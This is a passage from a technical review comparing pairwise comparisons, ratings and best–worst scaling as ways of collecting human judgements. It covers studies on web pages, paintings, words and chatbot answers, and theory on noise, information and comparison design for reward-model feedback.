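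Across 533 sets of bars, the average error was about 4% when people compared the bars in pairs and 14% when they estimated percentages. Koczkodaj describes this as a fivefold improvement because he calculated the ratio of the two errors for each set and then averaged the ratios. Dividing one average error by the other gives a ratio of about 3.5.

With six bars, students judged 15 pairs but gave only six percentages. With three bars, they made three judgements in each format, and the errors were still 4.2% for pairs and 11.6% for percentages, so the number of judgements can't explain the whole gap. However, the students always gave percentages first, so they had seen the bars and had some practice when they started on the pairs.

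The experiment is also only loosely related to choosing between two items. A student who says that one bar is 1.8 times as long as another gives a number, so both interfaces collected ratings under Ou and colleagues' classification. To estimate a bar's share of the total, students also had to consider all the other bars, which may be why the error rose from 11.6% with three bars to 16.6% with six. The result supports showing two items together, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people should answer with a choice or a number.

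### Agreement about search results

In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) compared the formats using web pages that search engines had returned for 51 queries. Six Microsoft employees experienced in such work judged the pages' relevance. For some queries they labelled each page Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect. For others they picked the more relevant of two pages and couldn't declare a tie, though they could mark a page as bad. No assessor saw the same query in more than one format, so nobody could carry impressions from one to the other.

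Assessors often disagreed about the labels. When one called a page Good, another was more likely to call it Fair (35%) than Good (29%). This could be because some assessors were more lenient than others, so Carterette and colleagues also worked out which page in each pair each assessor had rated higher. Two assessors agreed on about 66% of these inferred preferences, compared with about 76% when they chose between pages directly.

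The result depends on how one treats ties, where two pages get the same label. Given how often the assessors used each label, two randomly chosen pages would tie about a quarter of the time. Carterette and colleagues broke these ties with a coin flip, which counts them as guesses. They also considered what would happen if assessors had broken ties consistently. Direct choices remained significantly better as long as assessors would have agreed on up to about 70% of the ties, but ratings were significantly better above 80%.

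The assessors agreed on about 76% of the direct choices, but that figure includes many pairs in which one page was obviously better. They would probably have agreed less often about pages with the same label, so direct choices probably have an advantage here. But at least some of that advantage comes from the rating scale having only five points rather than from people being worse at rating.

Assessors took a median of 2.9 seconds to choose between two pages and 6.3 seconds to label one. Even when a page in the pair was new to them, choosing took only 3.9 seconds. Their choices were transitive more than 99% of the time, but this isn't evidence that the choices were right, because someone who always picked the longer page would also be perfectly consistent.

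In a third version, assessors could say that they "definitely" preferred a page. When one assessor chose this answer, another gave the same answer only 25% of the time if the preferred page was on one side of the screen, and 13% if it was on the other. They usually agreed on which page was better, but not on whether the preference was definite.

### Agreement about paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. Their dataset, PPAINT, has three categories, each with 50 paintings and five experts. The experts first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs on the same qualities, and could call a tie.

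Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking for each quality and compared the formats on four measures. They averaged the results over all 15 combinations of category and quality.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W: agreement among the five experts' rankings | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
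| Share of good, medium and poor triplets in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of pairs on which an expert matches the panel | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Kendall's W is 1 if all rankings are identical and near 0 if a large panel ranks at random. With five experts, the average correlation between two experts' rankings is (5W − 1) / 4, which is about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations. In a related analysis, the gap was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration.

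Three of the four measures show only that experts agreed with each other. The triplet test is closer to a test of accuracy, because it uses quality levels that experts had settled by discussion. It also shows the smallest gap between the two formats. But those levels were still opinions, and experts with a shared taste would do well on this test too.

For each quality, an expert's ranking drew on 612 choices in the comparison format but only 50 scores in the rating format. The whole study collected 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues say that two further analyses equalise the number of judgements and the number of experts, and conclude that the advantage of comparisons comes from the format itself.

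In the first analysis, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into a win, loss or tie on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 29% when the answers were inferred from ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. This is a reasonable test of errors per judgement because it looks at one pair at a time and doesn't let comparisons benefit from averaging. The experts' work still differed between the formats, since with ratings all 612 answers came from only 50 scores.

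The second analysis uses fewer experts. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the whole panel's, compared with 0.79 for one expert's ratings. With three experts, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.91. But each expert still made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings. Zhao and colleagues also checked each ranking against the full panel's ranking in the same format, so the analysis measures how stable the rankings were, not how accurate.

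Ties probably explain part of the remaining gap. One expert gave 81% of paintings a 1 or a 5. Even if she used both equally often, about a third of her pairs would tie, losing many distinctions she might have made in a comparison. When Zhao and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of experts with Kendall's tau, comparison led by only 0.552 to 0.532. If they used the version of tau that corrects for ties, that would partly explain why this gap is so much smaller than the one in correlations. A finer scale might have improved the ratings.

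The fixed order is another problem. All the experts had studied and scored every painting before they compared any, and Zhao and colleagues accept that this may have helped the comparisons. They also tried to help the ratings by giving the experts reference paintings for each score, which stayed available throughout.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings about 7. By the standard formula for averaging raters, ratings from about nine experts would be as reliable as comparisons from five, and would take about 13 hours. This assumes that the extra experts would agree with the panel as well as its members agreed with each other. The study gives fairly good evidence that comparisons make experts more consistent, but it doesn't show that the improvement justified another 100 hours of their time.

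### Fusing comparisons and ratings

Zhao and colleagues used both formats to produce their final scores. Comparisons give a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, so they used ratings to fix both. For each category and quality, they chose three to six "anchors", which were paintings that most experts had scored similarly at around 2, 3 or 4. They then used a version of Elo, a rating system from chess, which works as follows:

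1. Every painting starts with 1,500 points.
2. After each comparison, the two paintings exchange points according to how surprising the result was. On the first pass, the winner takes 16 points from the loser if the two have equal points and neither is an anchor. The exchanges shrink slightly with each pass, and by the last they are about half as large.
3. After each pass through all the comparisons, every anchor moves 15% of the way towards a target based on its rating. The targets for neighbouring ratings, such as 3 and 4, are 400 points apart.
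4. After 150 passes, an S-shaped curve converts a painting's points, q, into a score from 1 to 5.

The curve is

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)),

where a and b are the values that best fit the anchors' ratings.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, and the same painting scored higher in both sets for 98.5% of pairs. Without anchors, the average difference was 0.28 points.

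This agreement shows that the choice of statistical model made little difference. It isn't evidence that the scores are accurate, because both models used the same comparisons and anchors. The order also changed little when Zhao and colleagues left out the anchors, so the main benefit of fusion was a scale on which a 4 means roughly what the experts meant by it.

### Recognising one's own ranking

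When someone's ratings and choices imply different orders, as they often do in feedback on AI systems, the researcher can ask her which order is right. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, did this with 600 online workers and ten popular paintings. Each worker chose a painting from each of the 45 possible pairs, rated every painting from one to five stars, and scored every painting with any positive whole number. The worker then saw the three resulting rankings, unlabelled and in random order, and marked how well each reflected her preferences.

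The ranking from comparisons was the clear favourite of 243 workers, against 107 for stars and 98 for numbers. The rest had no single favourite. The average marks out of five were closer, at 4.30 for comparisons, 3.89 for stars and 3.74 for numbers.

This experiment comes closest of all these to testing accuracy about preferences, because each worker judged the results against her own taste. That standard is still imperfect, because workers tended to favour the ranking from whichever method they had used last, which suggests that some were recognising their recent answers. To control for this, Checco and Demartini assigned 100 workers to each of the six possible orders of the methods, and every group favoured the ranking from comparisons most.

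Ties may have hurt the star ratings, since rating ten paintings on a five-point scale must produce at least five tied pairs. But another method let workers choose their own scale of whole numbers, so they could avoid ties, and it did no better than stars. Many workers said they found it hard to choose and adjust the scale.

A more serious problem is that the ranking from comparisons used 45 answers, while each of the others used only ten. In a full set of comparisons each painting appears nine times, so one careless choice has little effect on the ranking, whereas one careless rating can move a painting several places. The workers' preference for the ranking from comparisons therefore doesn't show that they made fewer errors per judgement when comparing.

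## Which format gives more accuracy per minute

The fairest comparison of the two formats would give each the same amount of participants' time, but none of the experiments above did this. Most of the answer can come from theory, and some of the rest from separate measurements of speed.

### Error grows at the same rate in both formats

Shah and colleagues proved a theorem comparing the two formats when each gets n judgements of d items. In the rating format, people score each item n/d times, and each score is the item's latent score plus normal noise with standard deviation σc. In the comparison format, people judge every pair equally often. Their choices follow Thurstone Case V, and the noise in the difference between two items has standard deviation σo.

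The theorem concerns minimax error, which is the error that the best possible method of estimation makes on the hardest set of true scores. For ratings, the average squared error per item is

d σc² / n.

For comparisons, it lies between

0.0008 κ · d σo² / n and (5 / κ²) · d σo² / n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σo)(1 − Φ(2B/σo)) and B is the furthest that any score can be from the average.

In both formats, the error depends on d/n, so a researcher who doubles the number of items needs twice as many judgements to keep the same error. Although the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, she doesn't need a precise answer for every pair, because each comparison involving an item helps to place it. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise and on how spread out the scores are, not on the number of items or judgements.

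The theorem doesn't show exactly how much noisier ratings must be than comparisons before comparisons become more accurate. When κ has its largest possible value, 1/4, the limits on the error from comparisons are 0.0002 and 80 times dσo²/n. Comparisons are then guaranteed to be more accurate only if the variance of the noise in ratings is more than 80 times that in comparisons. Shah and colleagues advise researchers to measure the noise in both formats first, using a few questions with known answers.

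### The same number of judgements

We can get a more precise result for items that are nearly equal, which are also the hardest to rank. The variance of the estimated difference between two items' scores determines how often we rank them in the wrong order.

With ratings, each item gets n/d scores, so its average has variance dσc²/n. The difference between two averages has twice that variance, or 2dσc²/n.

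With comparisons, the calculation takes three steps.

1. A comparison records only the sign of a noisy difference. If the two items are nearly equal, the standard formula for statistical information makes this as useful as an exact reading of the difference with variance (π/2)σo².
2. If the researcher spreads n comparisons evenly over all d(d − 1)/2 pairs, each pair gets m = 2n/(d(d − 1)) of them.
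3. The other items provide indirect evidence. Comparing A with C and C with B, m times each, is worth m/2 direct comparisons of A with B. There are d − 2 such routes, so the evidence about A and B adds up to m + (d − 2)m/2 direct comparisons, which simplifies to n/(d − 1).

The variance of the difference is therefore about (π/2)(d − 1)σo²/n.

Suppose that comparing doesn't reduce noise at all, so that a person's choice between two items is as noisy as the difference between her two ratings. Then σo² = 2σc², and comparisons need

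(π/2) · (d − 1)/d

times as many judgements as ratings. For a long list this is about 1.57. For example, take 50 items, a σc of 1 and 1,000 judgements. The variance is 0.10 with ratings and 0.154 with comparisons. Two items half a unit apart come out in the wrong order about 6% of the time with ratings and 10% with comparisons. The researcher would need about 1,540 comparisons to match the 1,000 ratings.

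Nearly all of this penalty comes from recording only which item won. If people could report the exact size of the noisy difference, the factor of π/2 would disappear and the formats would perform almost equally well. The two-point rating scale had the same penalty, and a comparison is in effect a two-point rating with the other item as the threshold. With only two items in the set, comparisons need about a fifth fewer judgements than ratings, because each judgement covers both items.

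A comparison gives less information about the gap between two items when that gap is larger. If the gap equals the standard deviation of the noise, a comparison gives 69% as much information as it would for equal items, and at twice that gap it gives 21%. This loss affects the estimated distances more than the estimated order, because people rarely misorder items that far apart.

Comparisons can overcome the penalty if they are less noisy. On a long list, the comparison noise σo has to be below about 1.13 times the rating noise σc. If comparing brought no benefit, σo would be 1.41σc, so it has to be about 20% lower than that. Shah and colleagues conclude from their experiments that σo is typically below 1.41σc, but this doesn't establish that it is below 1.13σc. We can roughly convert their 2015 error rates into noise levels by treating all pairs in a task as equally hard. By this estimate,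 σo is well below the 1.13σc threshold for circles and piano notes, above it for distances between cities, and too close to it to tell for ages and spelling mistakes.

### Leniency and speed

The calculation so far assumes that all raters use the scale in the same way. If each rating instead comes from a different rater, and raters' leniency varies with standard deviation σr, the variance of a rating is σc² + σr². A rater's leniency cancels out of her comparisons. If leniency varies as much as the noise does, matching 1,000 ratings of 50 items takes about 770 comparisons instead of 1,540. On a long list, the same accuracy takes fewer comparisons than ratings once σr exceeds about 0.76σc.

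This advantage disappears if every rater scores every item, because each rater's leniency then raises all the averages equally. It shrinks if each rater scores enough items for the researcher to estimate and subtract her leniency. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest when many people each judge a few items.

Speed can also reverse the result. If comparisons and ratings are equally noisy and the list is long, comparisons give more accuracy per minute when each takes less than 64% as long as a rating. Carterette and colleagues' assessors met this condition, taking 2.9 seconds to choose between two web pages and 6.3 to label one. At those speeds, 1,540 comparisons take 74 minutes and 1,000 ratings take 105.

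Other measurements favor direct rating. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about eight seconds on each comparison of paintings and seven on each rating, so comparisons would have needed about twice as much time in total. In Shah and colleagues' seven tasks, each comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a rating, assuming workers in the comparison version gave half as many answers.

The time people need to take in the items explains much of this variation. In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen (2011) timed 348 people as they rated films and product reviews on four scales. They remembered the films but had to read the reviews.

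| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| "Like" button | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| Thumbs up or down | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| Five stars | 4.1 | 16.4 |
| 100-point slider | 5.1 | 17.1 |

The slider took 31% longer than thumbs for films but only 10% longer for reviews, where reading took up most of the time. Five stars took about as long as thumbs, with no statistically significant difference. These averages understate the time per completed rating, because Sparling and Sen divided the time on each page by the number of items shown, including those people didn't rate. People rated only 56% of the films, mostly because they hadn't seen the others.

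Comparing long, unfamiliar items is slow because people have to read two of them for each answer. Suppose reading a review takes 12 seconds and answering takes three, whether the answer is a score or a choice. A rating then takes 15 seconds, and a comparison of two unfamiliar reviews takes 27. If both formats are equally noisy and the list is long, 157 comparisons are needed to match the accuracy of 100 ratings. The comparisons take 71 minutes and the ratings take 25. The gap narrows if the same person sees each review several times and remembers it. Reading time hardly matters for films, songs or restaurants that people already know.

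### Bits per rating and bits per second

Another approach is to measure interface bandwidth directly. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) defines "preference bits" as the information a rating carries about the user's preference. It defines a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if one placed a certain value on something.

Nobody can observe the preference itself, so they use two ratings of the same film by the same user at different times. If only her preference connects the two ratings, the data-processing inequality implies that

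information in rating 1 about rating 2 ≤ information in a rating about the preference.

The left side can be calculated from the ratings alone, so it gives a lower bound on the preference bits. Suppose users give thumbs up and thumbs down equally often and repeat their earlier answer 86% of the time. One answer then carries about 0.42 bits about the other. If each user either likes or dislikes a film and presses the wrong button at random, an 86% repeat rate implies a 7% error rate. Each answer then carries about 0.62 bits about the preference, so the bound can be well below the true value.

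Kluver and colleagues applied the method to film ratings that Cosley and colleagues had collected on three scales. They then used Sparling and Sen's timings to estimate bits per second.

| Scale | Most it could carry | Preference bits per rating (lower bound) | Preference bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-point | 1.0 | 0.423 | 0.108 |
| 6-point | 2.6 | 0.825 | not estimated |
| 10-point | 3.3 | 0.813 | 0.188 |

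The ten-point scale conveyed almost twice as much information as the two-point scale and took only slightly longer, so it also did better per second. It conveyed no more than the six-point scale. But the per-second figures combine data from different people in different studies. The ten-point estimate implies 4.3 seconds per rating, although Sparling and Sen did not time a ten-point scale. Kluver and colleagues proposed a direct experiment, in which users would rate films twice on randomly assigned scales, but had not yet run it.

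The method assumes that a user's two ratings are independent given the user's preference, and that the preference doesn't change between them. If users remember their earlier answer and repeat it, the ratings agree too well, and the result may no longer be a lower bound. If the preference changes, the ratings agree less and the bound is lower than it could be, but it is normally still valid.

Calculations that pool many users also count some leniency as preference. A lenient user gives high ratings both times she rates a film, which makes one rating a better predictor of the other in the pooled data, but her leniency doesn't help rank her films.

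Suppose a person chooses between two items that are equally likely to be the better one, and errs 20% of the time. Each choice carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about which item is better. With 10% errors it carries 0.53 bits, and with 30% it carries 0.12. At the 20% error rate, the person would have to make each choice in about 1.5 seconds to match the ten-point scale's 0.188 bits per second. This calculation favors comparisons, because 0.28 bits is the full information rather than a lower bound. Two independent answers to the same question would agree 68% of the time, so Kluver and colleagues' method would give only 0.10 bits per choice.

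Ratings look several times better by this measure, but the equal-budget calculation gave them an advantage of only a factor of 1.57. The measures differ partly because the bits from repeated ratings of a film can't simply be added together. The first rating shows whether the film is roughly good or bad, but the tenth mostly repeats what the others have shown. Preference bits are therefore most relevant to a recommender system that gets one rating per film from each user. For a researcher who collects many judgements of every item, the variance of the estimated differences is a better guide.

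### Which pairs to compare

A researcher can rank 50 items without comparing all 1,225 pairs. The items have slightly more than 2²¹⁴ possible orders, and a comparison can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining, so she needs at least 215 comparisons to guarantee the right order, even if nobody makes mistakes. A simple method takes at most 237. She adds one item at a time to a sorted list, comparing it first with the middle item, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on.

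The method is fragile because a single wrong answer can send an item to the wrong half of the list. If 20% of answers are wrong, each comparison provides at most 0.28 bits of information, so even an ideal method would need about 770 comparisons. Researchers with noisy answers usually spread their comparisons more widely and fit a model to the answers.

How well this works depends on the comparison graph. Shah and colleagues proved that some graphs use comparisons so inefficiently that the error grows faster with the number of items than it does for other graphs. The table applies the earlier calculation to 50 nearly equal items, with the same total number of comparisons for each graph, spread evenly over its pairs. It gives the average variance of the estimated difference between two items, relative to using all pairs.

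| Comparison graph | Pairs used | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every item with every other | 1,225 | 1 |
| Each item with four others at random | 100 | about 1.5 |
| Each item with one standard item | 49 | about 2 |
| Two groups of 25 with one pair between them | 601 | about 8 |
| A chain, each item with the next | 49 | 17 |

A chain does badly because placing the first item relative to the last requires adding up 49 estimated gaps, and the errors accumulate. The two groups do badly because their relative position depends on a single pair, which gets fewer than two comparisons when 1,000 are spread evenly over 601 pairs.

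Comparing each item with a few random others works well because many short chains of comparisons connect any two items. A sparse network is called an expander if every group of points has many links to the rest, and choosing partners at random usually produces one. Shah and colleagues recommend such networks for small budgets because a researcher can compare every linked pair without making all 1,225 possible comparisons. Comparing every item with a single standard also keeps the chains short. But if the standard is much better or worse than most of the others, the results will be predictable and provide little information.

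Shah and colleagues tested these predictions by having online workers judge circles, ages and distances. They assigned 140 workers per task, each to one of five graphs. Using all pairs generally gave the smallest error and the chain gave the largest, as the theory predicted.

They also conjectured an exact rule for how the worst-case error depends on the graph, based on the same quantity as the relative variances in the table. Lee and Courtade (2021) later confirmed one direction of the conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* and improved on the earlier lower bounds for the error.

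### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

In all these designs, the researcher chooses the pairs before anyone answers. She can also use earlier answers to avoid questions with predictable results, as Pollitt did with school portfolios. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this idea for training reward models, where researchers usually choose pairs at random and fit the Bradley–Terry model.

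Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, is named after the Swiss pairing system in chess tournaments and works much like Pollitt's. After a first round of random pairs, it then looks for the pairs with the highest estimated p(1 − p), and it stops when no informative pairs remain.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with known scores, which form 4,950 pairs. In one experiment, comparing every pair gave scores that correlated with the true ones at about 0.96. Swiss InfoGain did slightly better with about 550 comparisons. In another experiment, Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs with Bradley–Terry needed more than 17,500 to beat it. They calculate that Swiss InfoGain used 86% fewer comparisons.

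Better pairing alone is unlikely to explain a saving that large. In the simulation, the scores have a standard deviation of 200 points, and the better item wins about 90% of the time when the gap is 400 points. Random pairs then already provide about two thirds of the maximum information, so, ignoring ties, perfectly matched pairs could reduce the number of comparisons by only about a third. The rest of the saving probably has another cause, perhaps the way the simulation estimated scores from random pairs. It is also unclear why the same method used 550 comparisons in one experiment and nearly 2,500 in the other.

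The study measured accuracy against the true scores, so it avoids the inflated reliability that Bramley and Wheadon found with adaptive pairing. But it was a simulation with no human raters, and it counted every comparison as taking the same time. Real people may take longer over close pairs. With adaptive pairing, the researcher also has to wait for each round to finish before choosing the next pairs, whereas she can prepare random pairs in advance.

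### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling is a compromise between comparing two items and ranking a whole set. A person sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If she picks A as best and D as worst, the researcher knows that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C is missing, so one answer settles five of the six pairs. The researcher can then score each item with simple arithmetic:

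score = share of appearances as best − share of appearances as worst.

When a person picks the highest and lowest of k items, the answer orders 2k − 3 pairs. *Taboo language across the globe* collected word ratings this way and cites six items per trial as the best choice for quality and efficiency. With six items, each answer orders nine of the 15 pairs.

These implied pairs are worth less than separate comparisons, because a single mistaken impression of A affects every pair that includes A. Under a logistic model with nearly equal items, picking the best of k is worth 2(1 − 1/k) separate comparisons. Picking the best of four and then the worst of the remaining three is worth about 2.8, and doing the same with six items is worth about 3.3. Adding two more items makes sense if people can read them at a glance, as with single words, but probably not if they have to read two more essays. Shah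 and colleagues prove a related result, that the error grows at the same rate with the number of items being ranked whether people choose the best of two or the best of several.

Claims about efficiency sometimes compare formats that settle different numbers of pairs. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* says that scoring 50 items takes 1,225 trials with paired comparisons but only 50 with best–worst scaling. The 1,225 trials cover every pair, while 50 best–worst trials with four items each settle at most 250. A researcher satisfied with 250 pairs could also collect them one at a time, so a fair comparison is between 50 best–worst answers and roughly 140 separate choices.

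The most direct test against ratings is *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017). Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. In the rating format, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. In the best–worst format, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Both formats therefore collected 20 times as many answers as there were terms.

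Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the answers in half and measured how well the rankings from the two halves agreed. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with only three answers per term in each half, while ratings needed ten. By that measure, one best–worst answer was worth about 3.3 ratings. The logistic calculation gives about 1.8 if the noise is equal, so probably either the workers' best–worst answers were less noisy or differences in how they used the scale made their ratings worse.

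The advantage of best–worst scaling over ratings was largest for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. These phrases probably occupy a narrow part of the scale, which lowers the correlation in any format, but it fell much further with ratings. Workers who later rated the same term again also changed their answer 37% of the time, by an average of 1.3 points.

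Best–worst scaling isn't always highly reliable. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used it to measure how closely sentences were related in meaning in several African and Asian languages, and split-half reliabilities ranged from 0.64 to 0.96.

Best–worst scaling also seems more consistent than a full ranking. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) reports three experiments in which the two methods produced similar preferences, but people's best–worst answers were more stable when they repeated the task, even minutes later. Liang and colleagues suggest that people find it easy to identify extremes but may be indifferent between the middle items, which a ranking forces them to separate.

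It is less clear whether best–worst scaling saves time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave both formats the same number of answers but did not compare how long they took. Reaching a reliability of 0.95 took three best–worst answers or ten ratings for each term in the list. Since each best–worst answer covers four terms, workers had to read 12 terms in that format and ten in the rating format. If reading takes most of the time, best–worst scaling saves none. If a rating takes four seconds, a best–worst answer has to take less than about 13 seconds to save time, which seems achievable for single words but not for paragraphs.

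## How narrow or distracting interfaces distort the answers

The calculations of accuracy per minute assumed that people attend equally well to every item. Real interfaces often make this difficult, since a reader may have to scroll past one text to reach the next, or judge her fiftieth pair on a phone. If poor attention moves all her answers towards chance by the same factor, the researcher can compensate by collecting more of them. But if it affects some items more than others, or leads her to choose by habit, such as clicking on the left, collecting more answers only makes the researcher more confident in a wrong ranking.

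### Even and uneven losses of attention

In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing an item are a default plus attention times the true difference. If the default is zero and attention falls from 1 to 0.25 for every pair, all the log odds shrink to a quarter of their size. A Bradley–Terry fit then puts the scores closer together but keeps them in the right order.

When attention drops, the researcher needs more answers, because the information in each answer falls with the square of attention. Suppose she knows that two items are half a unit apart and wants to know which is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's formula, she needs at least 14 answers at full attention and at least 208 at an attention of 0.25.

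Uneven attention is worse. Suppose readers compare novels A and B with the same reference novel, R. A is 2 units better than R, but its merits are hard to see. B is only 1 unit better, but the difference is obvious.

| Novel | True lead over R | Attention | Log odds | Wins against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 62% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

A Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A, although A is one unit better. The researcher gets this wrong order about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons for each novel, and almost always with 1,000.

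Comparing A with B directly may not help. If she asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted ranking follows the win counts, and A ranks first only if it beats B more than about 55% of the time. Since A is 1 unit better than B, this requires an attention of at least 0.22 for that pair.

The fitted model can rank the items in the wrong order even when the majority is right for every pair. In an example of Xing's, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, but B beats C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. With 100 comparisons per pair, B has about 128 wins and A has about 120, so the model ranks B first. The researcher could get the right order here by following the majority for each pair, but she would then need many answers for every pair, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to use a model.

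### What the answers can't separate

A researcher who sees that A beats R 62% of the time can explain it in many ways:

| True lead of A over R | Attention | Default in favour of A | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Xing proves that the same problem applies to a whole set of comparisons. For any scores and levels of attention a researcher proposes, some set of defaults reproduces the observed percentages exactly. Even if defaults are ruled out, any scores that put the majority's choice first in each pair will fit if attention can vary. A larger reward model or more answers of the same kind can't show which scores are correct. The researcher needs other information, such as how the answers change when people have longer to judge.

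Some distortions can be detected because they make the comparisons inconsistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log odds add up along a chain of comparisons. In Xing's example, they are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C, but they are only 0.4. No set of scores can fit all three. This check needs a closed loop of comparisons, which the first example lacks because nobody compared A with B. It also can't detect a default that belongs to an item, such as a handsome cover, because such defaults add up correctly around every loop.

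*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) models some of these contradictions. It assumes that the items have one true ranking, but that which features stand out depends on the pair shown. This can explain why people make circular choices even when a true ranking exists. To use the model, a researcher has to describe the items' features and correctly assume which ones people notice.

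The ambiguity remains even when people can say they have no preference. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) describes a workshop where Montreal residents compared images of public spaces from two versions of an image generator. Of 2,100 answers, 700 favoured the version trained on local people's preferences, 300 favoured the original, and 1,100 were neutral. The neutral answers may mean the images were equally good, or that the residents couldn't see the relevant difference in a picture.

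### Evidence from votes and eye movements

Xing looked for circular patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, and keeping the largest connected group of models, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular, meaning no set of scores could produce it. Noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

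The votes therefore probably contain contradictions, but small ones. The evidence was also weaker when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models (p = 0.06). As Xing acknowledges, poor attention may not be the cause, because the votes combine many users and questions. If one model is good at code and another at poetry, circular results can appear even when everyone reads carefully. A small circular share also doesn't show that the ranking is nearly right, because a shared preference for long answers could distort the ranking without producing circular results.

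Xing found more direct evidence in data that Tavares and colleagues had collected from a laboratory task with known answers. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Xing estimated how strongly each person's choices responded to the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target. The most responsive person was six times as responsive as the least, which at the smallest gap corresponds to being right 94% of the time rather than 61%.

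If everyone judges every pair, these differences between people don't change the order, because each person's attention affects all the pairs alike. But if different people judge different pairs, the two items in a pair that happens to go to careless people will look closer than they are.

Eye movements were also related to the choices. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. For two equally good bars, this means choosing the one with the extra second about 71% of the time. People may look longer at a bar because they already favour it, so this isn't proof that looking changes the choice. If it does, a layout that draws the eye to one item will act as a default in its favour. (Response times also carried some information about the size of the gap, which the choices themselves lacked.)

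### The same answers, read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) presented the same words through two interfaces. They took 100 conversations, each with two language-model answers to the same message, and used a synthetic voice to turn the answers into speech. They then randomly assigned 106 people in the United States to read the answers or hear them.

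Both groups read the earlier conversation and received the two answers one after the other. They scored each answer from 1 to 100 with a slider that hid the number, then picked the better one or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once but could replay it after that. After Broukhim and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, each answer had about nine scores from each group.

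The two groups were similarly consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, a single person's scores had a reliability of 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. Averaging about nine people's scores raised these figures to 0.81 and 0.74. Neither difference between audio and text was statistically significant.

Yet the two groups gave the same answer the higher average score in only 53 of the 100 conversations, about what chance would produce. Even with noisy averages, they should have agreed on about 78 if reading and listening led to the same preferences and the gaps between answers were as reliable as the scores. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the gaps may well be less reliable than the scores.

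Listening shifted preferences one way for some conversations and the other way for others. The winning answer changed in 68% of the 40 conversations where the message couldn't be understood without what came before, and in 35% of the rest. When people explained their choices, listeners more often used words such as "user" and "help", while readers more often used words such as "detail" and "response". Longer answers got higher scores in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, who could see how long an answer was and skim it.

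Listeners also chose a winner on smaller differences than readers did. When people preferred one answer, their scores for the two differed by an average of 28 points for audio and 42 for text. A more expressive voice closed about 61% of the gap between audio and text after Broukhim and colleagues adjusted for how widely people spread their scores, so the flat voice may have made the answers sound more alike.

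Each trial took listeners 136 seconds on average and readers 79. At that rate, nine judgements of each of 100 pairs would take about 34 hours with audio and 20 with text. The extra time didn't make the listeners' ranking match the readers'. If the difference between the rankings is real, recruiting more listeners will only estimate the listeners' ranking more precisely.

We can't tell from the study which order is distorted. The listeners' order may be more useful for an assistant that speaks its answers. Broukhim and colleagues also based the 53% figure on scores, so it doesn't show whether direct choices would have changed more or less.

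### Sides and order

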